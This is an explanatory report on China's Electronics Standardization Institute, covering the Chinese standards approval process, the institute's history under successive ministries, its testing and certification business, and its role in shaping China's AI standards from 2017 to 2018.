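# The China Electronics Standardization Institute: its history and its place under China's industry ministry

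## What CESI is and how it fits into China's standards system

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is a state research institute in Beijing that organises the writing of technical standards for electronics and information technology. It dates from 1963 and belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees Chinese manufacturing, telecommunications and software. It also tests and certifies products for paying customers.

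A technical standard is a shared specification, such as a vocabulary, a file format, a test method or a minimum level of safety. Standards matter to AI policy because they can turn broad aims such as "safe AI" into requirements that an inspector can check. In 2026 the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which runs the national standards programme, ordered work to begin on 29 mandatory standards. The first on its list was *Basic Security Requirements for AI Agent Applications* (the Chinese word for "security" also means "safety"). Once a mandatory standard takes effect, nobody in China may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that doesn't meet it. Whoever drafts a mandatory AI standard therefore helps decide which AI products can reach the Chinese market.

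### The kinds of standard and who approves them

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) stopped being a separate agency in 2018 and is now a name that China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), uses for its standards work. SAMR's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022), in force since March 2023, contain the basic rules. National standards have codes that begin with GB, from *guobiao*, "national standard". Ministries also issue sector standards for their own industries.

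| Kind | Code | Who approves it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | The State Council (China's cabinet), or SAC with its authorisation | Binding |
| Voluntary national standard | GB/T | SAC | Voluntary, with official encouragement to use it in government procurement and public services |
| National guidance document | GB/Z | SAC | Guidance only |
| Sector standard | SJ for electronics, other letters elsewhere | The responsible ministry | Voluntary, unless a law or the State Council provides otherwise |

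The great majority of standards in the system are voluntary. In October 2023, SAC's public database held 41,664 GB/T standards, 2,029 GB standards and 573 GB/Z documents. These figures exclude food safety, environmental protection and construction.

Mandatory standards cover health, the safety of life and property, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social administration. The ministries propose them, organise the drafting, collect comments and run the technical review. SAC decides whether each project goes ahead, numbers the finished standard and notifies foreign governments under World Trade Organization rules. SAMR's *Measures for the Administration of Mandatory National Standards* (2020) also require each standard to have a named department to supervise it and existing laws or regulations under which that department can deal with violations. A mandatory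 standard for AI agents therefore has to rely on legal powers that some department already holds.

GB/Z documents cover technology that is still developing and not yet ready for a full standard. Under SAMR's *Measures for the Administration of Sector Standards* (2023), a ministry may write a sector standard only where an industry needs a common requirement and no voluntary national standard covers it. It may not use one for matters that involve several ministries, or to create licences or qualifications.

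### How a voluntary national standard comes about

Under the 2022 Measures, a company, government department, association, private citizen or public institution such as CESI can propose a national standard to SAC, a ministry or the technical committee for the field. A company might, for example, propose a standard for describing the data used to train speech recognition systems.

A technical committee is a standing group of experts that SAC sets up to draft and review voluntary standards in one field. Each committee has a secretariat, an organisation that does its daily work, and CESI takes part in the standards system mainly by filling this role. According to its profile on the recruitment site Zhaopin, CESI is the secretariat for 17 national committees.

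If the committee backs the idea, it sends the proposal to the responsible ministry or industry association for review. It then applies to SAC with a form and a first draft. SAC has a specialist body assess the application, invites public comments for at least 30 days, and either issues a project plan or refuses and gives its reasons. SAC issues these plans in batches. The seventh batch of 2026 contained 397 projects for voluntary standards, of which 300 were new standards and 97 were revisions. CESI can suggest a project, help write the first draft and prepare the paperwork, but it cannot open the project itself.

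Once the plan is out, the committee has 18 months to submit a finished text, which can be extended by at most six months. A working group writes the draft and an explanatory document that covers the test evidence, compares the draft with foreign standards and explains how any serious disagreement was handled. The public then gets at least 60 days to comment, and the committee also asks ministries, companies, research institutes and consumer organisations for their views.

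CESI probably has its greatest influence during these months. The Measures assign the work to the committee and do not mention secretariats. But committee members have jobs elsewhere, and somebody has to convene the working group, maintain the draft and sort the comments. An organisation that does this for years learns which wording will pass and which companies will object.

The committee's members examine the revised draft at a meeting, under SAMR's rules for committee votes. CESI can organise that meeting, but the members decide. In a field without a committee, a panel of at least 15 experts reviews the draft. The panel needs a three-quarters vote to approve it, and nobody who worked on the draft may take part.

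A draft that passes goes to the ministry or association for a second review, and then to SAC. The specialist body checks the procedure, the technical content and the fit with existing law, including fair competition rules. SAC then approves the standard, numbers it and publishes it by announcement, again in bulk. SAMR's *National Standards Announcement No. 33* (2026), dated 30 July, approved 323 voluntary standards and seven amendments.

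CESI has no authority at this last stage. After publication, only SAC can officially interpret the standard, though it may let a committee answer technical questions. The committee must review the standard within about five years and recommend whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

MIIT, which owns CESI, can review a national standard proposal from a committee in its field before the application goes to SAC, and it can review the finished draft before SAC approves it. MIIT needs no outside approval for a sector standard, so the ministry and its own institutes can handle everything from first draft to publication.

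### A public institution directly under MIIT

CESI is a public institution (*shiye danwei*), a legal form the Chinese state uses for bodies that provide services such as research, schooling or health care. Public institutions are neither government departments nor companies. CESI is "directly under" MIIT, which means that there is no lower-level bureau or state-owned group between it and the ministry.

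In its Zhaopin profile, CESI says it provides the government with research and professional support for policy, industry management and strategic decisions, and sells technical services to everyone else. An English profile on the website of the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, titled *China Electronics Standardization Institute*, makes the same distinction between support for government and services to society.

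Like most Chinese public institutions, CESI has a president and a Communist Party secretary. As of 30 October 2026, Liu Xiangang was president and Zhu Xiumei was Party secretary, according to MIIT's report on CESI's trade union congress (2026). Lian Li, who chairs the trade union for the ministry's own organisations, came to supervise the congress. Zhu told the staff to carry out the instructions of the ministry's Party group and spoke of building CESI into the lead standards institute for the whole industry and information technology system. That ambition matters because MIIT also owns other institutes.

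The ministry's Party group most likely chooses CESI's leaders, as is usual for units directly under a ministry, but no appointment notice seems to be public.

An institute like CESI can draw on three sources of income: an annual allocation from the state budget, money for particular research projects, and fees. CESI's own budget does not appear to be public, so the share from each source is unknown. The *2026 Departmental Budget* of the China Academy of Industrial Internet, another public institution directly under MIIT, has one table for total income and another for money from the state treasury. CESI has the same legal status and probably also receives money from the state treasury, but the amount cannot be estimated from the academy's budget.

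CESI's fees are much better documented. It sells testing, calibration, certification, training and consulting under the brand Saixi, a Chinese rendering of its English initials, and has branches in Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Shanghai and Suzhou. The Guangzhou operation is a limited company in which CESI invested. According to its Zhaopin profile, it has more than 2,000 square metres of laboratories for testing products such as lighting, displays and batteries. A public institution can therefore own a business that competes for customers, and the same organisation can help write a standard and then charge companies for tests against standards.

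The size of the staff is almost as unclear. DevelopmentAid's *CESI*, a page in a directory of organisations that work on aid projects, lists between 501 and 1,000 staff as of December 2024. The directory gives no source, so the range indicates an order of magnitude at most.

### Three official names and many labels

CESI has three official names in Chinese, all for one organisation:

- 中国电子技术标准化研究院, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, shortened to 电子标准院.
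- 工业和信息化部电子工业标准化研究院, the MIIT Electronics Industry Standardization Research Institute.
- 工业和信息化部电子第四研究院, the MIIT Fourth Electronics Research Institute, shortened to 电子四院.

The ministry uses the second name in some of its own documents, such as an MIIT list of public service platforms for industrial technology, where it appears among 16 organisations that do testing. A reader who searches only for the first name will miss these documents.

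English descriptions vary even more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated CESI's 2018 white paper on AI standardization, called the institute "a think tank subordinate to" MIIT and the paper "government-issued". The United Nations Industrial Development Organization lists CESI as a "Government / Public entity" in *China Electronics Standardization institute(CESI)*. DevelopmentAid lists it as a consulting organisation.

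CESI calls itself a "public institution directly under MIIT", which is the most exact of the labels used for it. The others are each partly accurate. CESI does policy research, as a think tank does, but on behalf of the ministry that owns it. It sells advice like a consultancy, but it also runs national committees, which most consultancies do not. "Government body" reflects the ministry's ownership, though CESI cannot issue rules or punish anyone for breaking them. "Nonprofit" probably comes from the Chinese word *gongyixing*, "for the public benefit", which CESI uses to describe itself. The English word can wrongly suggest that CESI is independent of the state or has no paying customers.

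### The ministry's review meeting of February 2026

A meeting in Beijing on 3 February 2026 showed how the ministry and the institute deal with each other. MIIT's Electronic Information Department called the meeting to review the past year's standards work in its industry. Shi Huikang, the department's deputy director-general, attended, and officials from the ministry's Science and Technology Department passed on the ministry's latest instructions. SESEC, a European project that keeps a standards expert in China, summarised the meeting in *MIIT Reviewed Electronic Information Standardization for 2025*.

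Two CESI vice presidents, Fan Kefeng and Guo Nan, also attended. CESI's leaders presented their plans and reported on the institute's work to support the ministry, improve the management of sector standards, speed up the supply of new standards and deepen international cooperation. The agenda was that of a subordinate body reporting to its parent. CESI evidently helps to manage sector standards, which MIIT issues on its own authority.

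More than 60 people took part, including delegates from 23 national technical committees and three of MIIT's working groups for sector standards. The figure of 23 counts the committees that sent delegates, not the committees that CESI runs.

The meeting also called for technical organisations to write the standards and explain the requirements in language that industry understands. Industry associations should get companies to apply the standards, and the companies' experience should inform later revisions. The ministry therefore expects CESI's work to continue after a standard is published.

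### Who does what

SESEC's *Who is who in the Chinese standardization* describes how responsibility for standards is divided. SAC manages national standards and represents China in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). MIIT proposes mandatory standards and issues sector standards in 28 industrial fields, and it guides CESI's work. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A security standard for AI can therefore fall under a different authority from an industrial one. The transport and public security ministries also have their own powers over standards.

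Telecommunications has a separate set of organisations. The China Communications Standards Association, which MIIT's predecessor founded in 2002, writes standards for networks and mobile communications and runs two national committees, TC485 and TC543. MIIT also guides the association.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute that began in telecommunications, as its older English name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, shows. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a reference work on Chinese technology policy, describes it as subordinate to MIIT and as a source of advice on standards, technical trials and new technologies. CAICT's *Product and Service Guide* (2021) calls the academy a research public institution directly under MIIT, which gives it the same legal standing as CESI. The academy claims a leading part in supporting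 the drafting of 17 national-level and 112 ministerial policy documents since 2013. It also offers testing and certification.

CESI formally covers electronics and information technology, while CAICT and the communications association cover telecommunications, but their work overlaps. SESEC lists cloud computing, big data, cybersecurity and virtual reality under both CESI and the association, and CAICT claims long experience in the first three. AI was not traditionally part of either field.

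When a national standard involves more than one ministry, SAC arranges talks between them, and any unresolved dispute goes to a coordination body under the State Council. That procedure is of little use when the rivals are two institutes of the same ministry. MIIT has to decide how to divide work between the two, including the work of MIIT/TC1, the committee for AI sector standards it set up in December 2024.

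## From the 1963 founding to a broad standards and testing institute

CESI opened in July 1963, the year China set up the Fourth Ministry of Machine Building to run its electronics industry. The month comes from *CESI is the Latest OpenChain Partner and Third-Party Certifier*, a much later announcement by the OpenChain Project, an open source software group. No founding decree for the institute seems to be public, so its first tasks must be inferred from what the industry needed and what its standards looked like.

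### Common specifications for a planned industry

In the 1950s Chinese factories mostly used Soviet standards, which came with the plants built with Soviet aid. Relations with Moscow then worsened. According to Wei's *China's Standards Development Strategy and Foreign Policy*, China came to see its own national standards as a support for "self-reliance", and the government announced a ten-year standardization plan for 1963 to 1972. CESI opened in the plan's first year, and the two events are probably connected.

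The electronics industry that the institute served worked largely for the armed forces. Xie, Blanpied and Pecht (2005), in *China's Science & Technology in Electronics, Microelectronics, and Nano-Technologies*, list electronics and computers among the military and security fields that Chinese science focused on between 1949 and 1978. Chinese computers of the 1960s and 1970s served naval command, missile launches and satellite control, as well as oil fields. Civilian production was also large, and by 1976 China was the world's second-largest producer of radios.

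A radar set contains thousands of small parts from many factories. Central planners assigned each radar maker its suppliers, so a maker that received capacitors of the wrong size, or capacitors that failed in the heat, could not change supplier as it could in a market. A common specification fixed a part's dimensions, electrical values and tests, so one factory's capacitor could replace another's on the assembly line or in a field repair.

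Specifications of this sort could be very narrow. SJ 1636-1980, from the electronics ministry's series, covers two types of silicon power transistor, the 3DD151 and the 3DD152. SJ 1637-1980 covers the next two. The type names also follow a standard, so an engineer in any factory could tell from the name what kind of part it was. In "3DD151", the 3 means a device with three terminals, the first D means silicon in the NPN arrangement (one of the two basic transistor layouts), the second D means high power at low frequency, and 151 is a serial number.

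It is not certain that CESI drafted those two documents. But Lin (1988), in *The Effect of Chinese Standardization on U.S. Export Opportunities*, says that each ministry's own standardization office or institute wrote most of its standards in the 1950s and 1960s. Lin was a CESI engineer visiting the US standards agency, and the report is the best early account of the institute. National standards were rare between 1958 and 1978, when Wei puts the average at fewer than 100 new ones a year for the whole economy. CESI likewise describes its early focus as "single-standard development" in its entry with the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO).

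The institute still does some of this work. MIIT's *2022年第四批推荐性国家标准制修订计划* (2022), a draft plan for voluntary national standards, lists CESI first among three drafters for a revision of GB/T 249, the standard that defines part names such as 3DD151. It also lists CESI as a drafter of the standards for these parts' letter symbols and outline dimensions. The existing standard for outline dimensions dated from 1987.

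### The ministries that owned it

CESI has had six owners, counting the electronics ministry twice. That ministry merged with machine building in 1988, became independent again in 1993, and ceased to exist in 1998. Some reference works repeat two mistakes about these dates from a short encyclopedia entry. For example, Dodis' *China/Viertes Ministerium für Maschinenbau*, an entry in a Swiss database of diplomatic documents, correctly dates the Fourth Ministry from 1963 to 1982 in its heading, but its text puts the merger in March 1993 and the return of an independent electronics ministry in March 1998.

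| From | Owner | What is documented about CESI itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Fourth Ministry of Machine Building | Its founding in July; the link to the ministry is an inference from later owners |
| 1982 | Ministry of Electronics Industry | Its role as the ministry's standardization organisation |
| April 1988 | Ministry of Machine-Building and Electronics Industry | Its work at the time of the merger, but no change because of it |
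| March 1993 | Ministry of Electronics Industry, re-established | A test centre's entry into an international scheme in 1994 |
| March 1998 | Ministry of Information Industry | Its status directly under the ministry |
| 2008 | MIIT | The same status, and the current Chinese names |

The 1982 change was mainly in name. CIA's *The Management of China's Electronics Industry* (1985), an unclassified memorandum, describes the Ministry of Electronics Industry as "formerly the Fourth Ministry of Machine Building". The ministry controlled at least 55 research institutes and some 2,400 enterprises with more than a million workers, and it made goods for civilian and military users. The memorandum doesn't mention CESI, but its figures give an idea of how many factories had to build to the same specifications.

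Schier, in *Ein kurzer Überblick über die 1. Plenartagung des VII. Nationalen Volkskongresses*, reported in April 1988 that the National People's Congress had merged the electronics ministry with the State Machine-Building Commission. Lin, writing in June, noted in a footnote that the ministry "has just been combined with another ministry". The joint ministry lasted five years. Schier (1993), in *Die 1. Tagung des VIII. Nationalen Volkskongresses*, recorded its end and the return of a separate electronics ministry, as part of a reform that undid most of the 1988 changes. The ministry remained responsible for military electronics. *Ministry of Electronics Industry* (2000), a page by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), mentions several thousand military research projects. How much of that work involved CESI is unknown, although Lin noted that the ministries' standards institutes also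 handled military standards.

The 1998 reform probably mattered most for CESI's later position. According to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Reform Program for State Council Departments*, the government combined the electronics ministry with the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications to form the Ministry of Information Industry. FAS's *China/Telecom*, a spring 1998 report, adds that the former posts minister, Wu Jichuan, took charge, with two vice ministers from the posts side and three from electronics. The merger brought CESI and the telecommunications researchers whose academy is now CAICT, previously under separate ministries, into the same one.

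Many other electronics institutes soon left the ministry. In March 2002 the government put 46 of them, together with 26 companies, into a new state-owned corporation, the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. edu.cn's *China Reshapes Research Institutes on Electronics* (2002) quoted the hope that this would push "previously closed institutes" into the market. CESI stayed with the ministry, which made sense because a standards institute inside one large manufacturer would have had trouble acting for that manufacturer's competitors. CESI and the corporation still work together, and the corporation's 13th institute is another of the three drafters for the GB/T 249 revision.

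MIIT followed in 2008. The National People's Congress adopted the plan for it on 15 March (China Law & Practice, *The 1st Session of the 11th National People's Congress, Plan on Reform*, 2008), and the ministry formally began work on 29 June (Tanaka, *工業・情報化部の発足*, 2008). Fierce Network's *China sets bigger role for comms ministry govt shake up* described the new body as the old information ministry with more powers and a new name, and noted that the old one already set technical standards for IT. The change was probably small for CESI. The OpenChain announcement, which concerns a 2020 standard, still places CESI under the Ministry of Information Industry, so its description was at least twelve years out of date.

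CESI's older Chinese names ended in *suo*, the ordinary word for a research institute. Its current ones end in *yuan*, which usually means a larger institution and is often translated as "academy", though CESI's English name kept "Institute" throughout. The upgrade probably came in the early 2010s, and it is unclear whether it gave CESI any new powers. The "Fourth" in "Fourth Electronics Research Institute" is a number in a series of electronics institutes, in which the Fifth is a testing institute in Guangzhou, and does not refer to the Fourth Ministry.

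### How the institute worked in 1988

Lin's report shows that CESI did much more than write specifications. The State Bureau of Standards, a forerunner of SAC, approved each project and assigned it to a managing body, which received money for research and drafting. Organisations competed for these assignments, and most went to standards institutes, though research bodies and companies could win them too. The managing body formed a working group of interested parties, sent out a draft for one or two months of comment and revised it. For satellite ground stations, for example, the Institute of Communication, Measurement and Control drafted the standards and CESI coordinated the work.

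The finished draft then needed approval from the standards institute's engineering department, the ministry and, for a national standard, the Bureau. Lin considered the institute's approval the most important, because the institute checked both the procedure and the engineering. CESI therefore had a formal power over other organisations' drafts that it lacks under today's rules.

Standards were also harder to ignore in 1988 because, according to Lin, state agencies sponsored the projects and made the results compulsory. To help factories understand the standards, the institute ran seminars for managers, designers and inspectors and published guides. It also circulated, and may have sold, standards and periodic reports on new ones from China and abroad. It relied on manufacturers to try out test methods in their laboratories and on their production lines. CESI's present training and information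 businesses grew out of work of this kind.

### From specifications to laboratories

The first of two pressures that pushed the institute towards testing was domestic reform. Xie and colleagues describe a 1985 Party decision that sharply cut the budgets of research institutes at the Chinese Academy of Sciences to make them earn money from contracts with enterprises. Institutes under the ministries faced reform or closure in the years that followed. The CIA memorandum, also from 1985, mentions financial incentives for institutes to work with factories and calls electronics the focal point of many of the reforms. It is not known whether CESI's own budget shrank, but the institute had good reason to look for paying customers.

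Foreign trade also created demand for testing, because buyers abroad could not inspect every Chinese factory and wanted test reports from an organization they trusted. China set up a quality assessment system for electronic components in 1981 and joined the international system, known as IECQ, in 1983. Lin reported that by 1988 the Chinese system had about 20 approved manufacturers, three independent test laboratories and more than 30 certified products. IECQ members accepted one another's certified components without further testing.

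China divided the main jobs in this scheme among four bodies. CESI was the national standards organisation, a certification committee represented China, another institute under the electronics ministry supervised inspection, and the National Institute of Metrology handled calibration, the checking of measuring instruments against a reference.

CESI was nevertheless already testing products in other fields. Lin says the state inspection administration for imports and exports had accredited a CESI laboratory for safety tests. IECEE's *Safety & EMC Testing Center of Electronics Industry (SEC)* lists a centre with CESI's web address that joined an international scheme for electrical products on 1 January 1994. EMC, or electromagnetic compatibility, concerns whether devices interfere with one another. Laboratories in the scheme test a product once, and certifiers in other member countries can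 use the result.

After 2008, CESI's wholly owned subsidiary CESI Technology became an official test centre for HDMI, the cable standard for televisions, according to the trade magazine TWICE. It also became one for DisplayPort, a rival connection, according to VESA's *CESI Technology Company, Ltd. Approved as DisplayPort® Authorized Test Center*. The Guangzhou subsidiary went into lighting. Its profile on Zhaopin claims that it was the first Chinese laboratory to take part in a US government comparison of LED measurements and get a satisfactory result.

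Some of these arrangements brought suppliers close to the drafting of standards. TV Technology's *Chinese standards body, Tektronix partner on DTV lab* describes a joint digital television laboratory that was to help develop China's new television standards. The American instrument maker Tektronix provided picture and signal analysers. CESI got expensive equipment, and Tektronix had its instruments in the laboratory where people worked out how to measure compliance. A competitor might reasonably have asked whether the standards favoured Tektronix, though the arrangement alone doesn't show that they did.

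### The Chinese counterpart of international committees

China joined the IEC in 1957 and ISO in 1978. Wei reports that by 1985 it took part in all 80 of the IEC's technical committees. But only 21 Chinese experts were active in the working groups, and in just 14 of about 700 groups, so China had little part in writing standards.

The State Bureau of Standards held China's membership and, according to Lin, usually left the seats on individual committees to the ministries. In electronics, much of this work fell to CESI. An organisation in this role, known in China as a domestic counterpart, receives international drafts, circulates them to Chinese companies and laboratories, and prepares China's comments and votes. A table of Chinese standards law by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, lists rules of October 1992 that set out the procedures for this work and the duties of the organisations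 involved.

The Bureau's policy barred national standards from referring directly to ISO or IEC documents that China had not first adopted. Several ministries objected because they wanted to use the international text without waiting for adoption. Lin reports that the Bureau had become more flexible by 1988, at least for IECQ component standards.

Trade negotiations then made the counterpart's job more important. China applied in 1986 to join the world trade system and entered the World Trade Organization in 2001. Members have to base their technical rules on relevant international standards where these exist. Wei notes that by the end of 1998 China had cut mandatory standards to 2,487 out of 18,784 national standards, or 13 percent. An IEC draft that a CESI engineer commented on might now become a Chinese standard, though this could take many years. MIIT's 2022 plan includes a word-for-word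 adoption of the IEC's general rules for semiconductor devices, which date from 2006.

CESI's secretariats include that of TC28, the national committee for information technology standards. The committee dates from 1983, when it covered computers and information processing. Its main international counterpart is ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee that ISO and the IEC set up for information technology in 1987. The Chinese AI subcommittee later became part of TC28.

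Two descriptions of CESI give an idea of how its portfolio grew:

| Source | Date | National committee secretariats | National working groups | International committees covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity Standards Alliance | Undated, 2008 or later | 11 | Not given | 54 |
| SESEC | Undated, 2018 or later | 17 | 14 | 55 |

The date ranges follow from the government bodies that each text mentions. The Connectivity Standards Alliance profile refers to MIIT, and SESEC refers to SAMR, which did not exist before 2018. The profile with 11 secretariats is probably the older one. If so, CESI gained six national committees while its international coverage hardly changed, so its growth was mostly domestic. SESEC lists working groups on the internet of things, intelligent manufacturing and AI, newer fields than transistors or connectors. Neither row can serve as a count for 2016.

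The figure of 55 counts the IEC and JTC 1 committees and subcommittees for which CESI organises the Chinese side, not international committees that CESI runs.

### Writing the standard and selling the certificate

On 28 October 2013 the ZigBee Alliance, an industry group for low-power wireless devices such as smart light bulbs, authorised CESI to test products for its certification programme. The authorisation, announced in *China Electronics Standardization Institute Becomes First China-Based ZigBee Authorized Test Service Provider* (2013), at first covered wireless platforms and lighting. Chinese manufacturers could now have their products tested in China and in their own language. A longer version of the announcement, *ZigBee Alliance authorizes China Electronics Standardization Institute for test service provider*, praises testing by "independent agencies such as CESI" and credits CESI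 with a leading role in China's own standards for the internet of things. Although CESI was independent of the companies whose products it tested, its role in setting Chinese standards made it less clearly independent of the wider field.

CESI's later agreement with the OpenChain Project is a more direct case, because the institute took on both roles for the same family of standards. The project develops ISO/IEC 5230, an international standard for tracking the licences of the open source software a company uses. CESI became a certifier for the 2020 version. A software company can pay CESI to examine its procedures and, if they meet the requirements, receive a certificate to show customers. In the same announcement, Yang Liyun, who directed CESI's cloud computing research office, said that CESI would also "assist in developing next generation versions" of the standards. Certified companies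 can then return for another assessment when a new version is released.

CESI has a fairly plain conflict of interest. A drafter that sells certificates benefits from requirements that are hard to check without outside help and from revisions that make old certificates out of date. Companies may also suspect that officials give the drafter's certificate more weight, whether or not they do. But there is a decent case for having the same body do both jobs, because people who assess companies learn which clauses nobody understands, and that knowledge is useful in a revision. CESI also cannot rewrite an international standard alone, since other participants have to agree, and it was not the project's only partner.

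CESI's public answer is general. In its profile on Zhaopin, it lists impartiality among its guiding principles and notes that its laboratories and certification bodies have government authorisation or outside accreditation. Accreditation helps ensure that a laboratory measures correctly and treats its customers alike, but it does much less to reduce the incentive to write standards that create demand for assessments. A stronger safeguard would be to have separate organisations write the standards and carry out the assessments, as China did for electronic components in the 1980s.

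## How CESI became the centre of AI standardization, 2017 to 2020

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a leader in AI by 2030. Its goals included having initial AI technology standards by 2020. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, counted 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards" in the plan and 26 of the word for "policy".

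The plan called for shared technical foundations, interoperability between systems, cybersecurity and privacy protection, and faster work on self-driving cars and service robots, as quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), a partial English version of a CESI white paper. MIIT's own action plan for 2018 to 2020 added a system for evaluating AI products. By mid-2020 CESI was running the main organisations that turned these goals into a list of projects.

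### Why the task fell to CESI

No official explanation for the choice seems to be public, but CESI's earlier work suggests the reasons. CESI already ran TC28, the information technology committee, which had worked on AI for years without treating it as a separate field. CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), its white paper on AI standardization, lists four vocabularies that China published between 2001 and 2006, on expert systems, speech, machine learning and neural networks. TC28's subcommittees had also produced specifications for Chinese speech recognition and were working on fingerprint and face recognition.

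Separate committees wrote standards for industrial robots and intelligent transport, and TC260 handled the security of biometric systems. Each kept to its own subject, and CESI complained in the white paper that nobody planned AI standards as a whole. TC28 had the broadest remit of these committees, so it was the natural place to start.

CESI was also China's channel to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the international committee for information technology. In the summer of 2017, JTC 1 surveyed its subcommittees and working groups about how much AI affected their work. The answers touched on privacy, safety, interoperability, ethics and much else. JTC 1 concluded that AI needed its own committee and approved one, SC 42, in October 2017. Two projects had already passed an international vote and moved to the new committee, one on AI concepts and terminology and one on a framework for systems that use machine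 learning.

CESI could take on the Chinese side of the new committee's work at once. That was probably a strong reason not to start a new institute, since a State Council deadline was less than three years away.

### The coordinating group of January 2018

In January 2018, SAC approved a national coordinating group for AI standards and put its secretariat at CESI. The group's official English name is usually given as the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group. SAC also approved an advisory group of prominent AI researchers. Synced's *China Aims to Get the Jump on AI Standardization* reported that the announcement coincided with the white paper. The two groups' job was limited to standards, although Synced described them as overseeing the nation's AI development.

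The coordinating group was to draft national plans and policies for AI standards, organise Chinese participation abroad and run trials of new standards. It also had to coordinate which technical committee took charge of which standard. For example, TC28's biometrics subcommittee was working on general requirements for face recognition devices, while TC260 was working on security requirements for online face recognition. Without some agreement on which committee covered what, a manufacturer could have to put the same camera through two sets of tests.

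SAC kept its power of approval, but as the group's secretariat, CESI could prepare the plans and see proposals from committees it did not run. This role was wider than running TC28, and CESI held it more than two years before China had a dedicated AI committee.

### What the white paper proposed

The white paper's title page names CESI as the compiling organisation and SAC's Second Industrial Department as the guiding one. According to the introduction, MIIT's Science and Technology Department also guided the early work. Ding and colleagues wrote that SAC issued the paper, which is understandable but doesn't make clear that CESI compiled it under the supervision of both SAC and MIIT.

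Sources also differ on the number of contributors. Ding and colleagues write "over two dozen" in one place and "more than 30" in another, and DigiChina also gives more than 30. The white paper itself lists 30 organisations. Twenty-one are companies, including Huawei, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance and the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. The others are five universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a software centre in Shanghai and CESI itself.

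CESI's case for acting quickly was mainly economic. It argued that China and other countries were at roughly the same early stage in developing AI standards, and that China could take a leading position if it moved fast. It also hoped that common formats would prevent large companies from using their software to lock in customers' data.

The white paper sorted AI standards into six parts and listed 31 that China urgently needed, all still at the planning stage. Ding and colleagues put the number at 23, but the paper's table has 31 entries.

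| Part of the framework | What it covers | Urgent standards |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Terminology, reference architecture, data, testing and evaluation | 3 |
| Platforms and support | Big data, cloud computing, sensors, chips, AI platforms | 6 |
| Key technologies | Machine learning, language, vision, human-computer interaction, biometrics, virtual reality | 17 |
| Products and services | Robots, vehicles, personal devices, online services | 1 |
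| Applications | Manufacturing, transport, medicine, finance, homes and others | 3 |
| Security and ethics | Security, ethics and privacy in all the other parts | 1 |

A smart speaker would fall under most of these headings. The foundational standards would define the terms, the platform standards would cover its chip, and the technology standards would specify how to test its speech recognition. Other standards would cover the finished product, its connection to household appliances and the protection of its owner's recordings.

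Eight of the 17 technology standards concerned voice interaction, including one for evaluating smart speakers. The choice reflects the products Chinese companies were selling in 2018. The white paper described general, human-level AI as a distant prospect and cited American experts who thought it unlikely for at least several decades. The standards it listed were therefore for narrow systems that recognised speech, analysed video or helped doctors read scans.

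CESI recommended creating platforms to test whether products conformed to the main AI standards. Testing would help buyers compare products whose makers all claimed high accuracy. It would also create more of the kind of work CESI sold, so the conflict of interest in its older testing business was likely to extend to AI.

### Safety, ethics and privacy

Section 3.3 of the white paper discussed dangers that hardly appeared in the list of urgent standards. On safety, CESI began with the fact that an AI system can keep making decisions without further instructions once a person has started it, and its designers may not be able to predict the consequences. CESI contrasted AI with nuclear technology, which needs expensive infrastructure that a government can monitor. It warned that people with the right skills could build AI products almost anywhere, and that the authorities would struggle to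 track how the programs spread.

CESI wanted developers to give AI systems goals that matched the interests and ethics of most people. It also wanted clear rules on whether the developer, manufacturer, service provider or user was liable when something went wrong. Since AI products often involve several countries, it called for China to help write universal principles and standards for safety.

The ethics passage has two main principles. The first is that AI should serve human welfare. CESI gave the example of a university that trains a program on past admissions decisions. If those decisions discriminated against women, the program could repeat and worsen the bias. The second is liability, which the paper divided into a duty of transparency for developers and a balance of rights and responsibilities for companies that use AI. People should be able to find out why a neural network gave a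 particular result. Companies should keep records and accept reasonable reviews of their algorithms, but could still protect their core parameters as trade secrets. The paper did not settle how a reviewer could explain a decision without access to those parameters.

CESI concluded that consent alone was not enough to protect privacy. Consent rules assume that people know what they are disclosing, but an AI system can infer facts they never agreed to share, and it can use one person's online behaviour to learn about friends and relatives. CESI said the law should regulate how organisations use data, including what they infer from it. It warned about misuse by government departments as well as companies, even though two government bodies supervised the document.

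Yet only one of the 31 urgent standards came under security, covering technical requirements for monitoring threats, and none came under ethics. This was partly because, as CESI observed, ethics and safety standards tend to lag behind technology and provoke more disagreement. A committee can agree on a test for speech recognition much more easily than on what a fair admissions program would do. Still, the list is better evidence of CESI's priorities in 2018 than the discussion of principles is.

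### The Beijing meeting of April 2018

The international SC 42 held its first full meeting in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018. CESI coordinated the Chinese delegation, and CESI's vice president, Sun Wenlong, led the delegation and presented the white paper. The delegates came from companies such as Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek, from universities and from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Ding and colleagues, 19 countries had full membership.

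The American National Standards Institute won the contest to run the new committee's secretariat. Ding and colleagues saw the Beijing venue and the choice of Wael Diab, a Huawei executive, as chair as a consolation of sorts for China. But ISO and the IEC require chairs to set aside national positions, so having a chair from a Chinese company did not give China an extra vote.

The meeting created a working group for foundational standards and three study groups to explore what standards the field needed. Liu Yuli of CESI became convener of the study group on computational approaches and the characteristics of AI systems. A convener organises the experts and keeps discussion moving, so the post gave CESI some influence over early drafts. Chinese delegates also proposed work on representing and compressing neural networks, which the white paper had listed as urgent, so CESI could promote the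 same idea at home and abroad within a few months.

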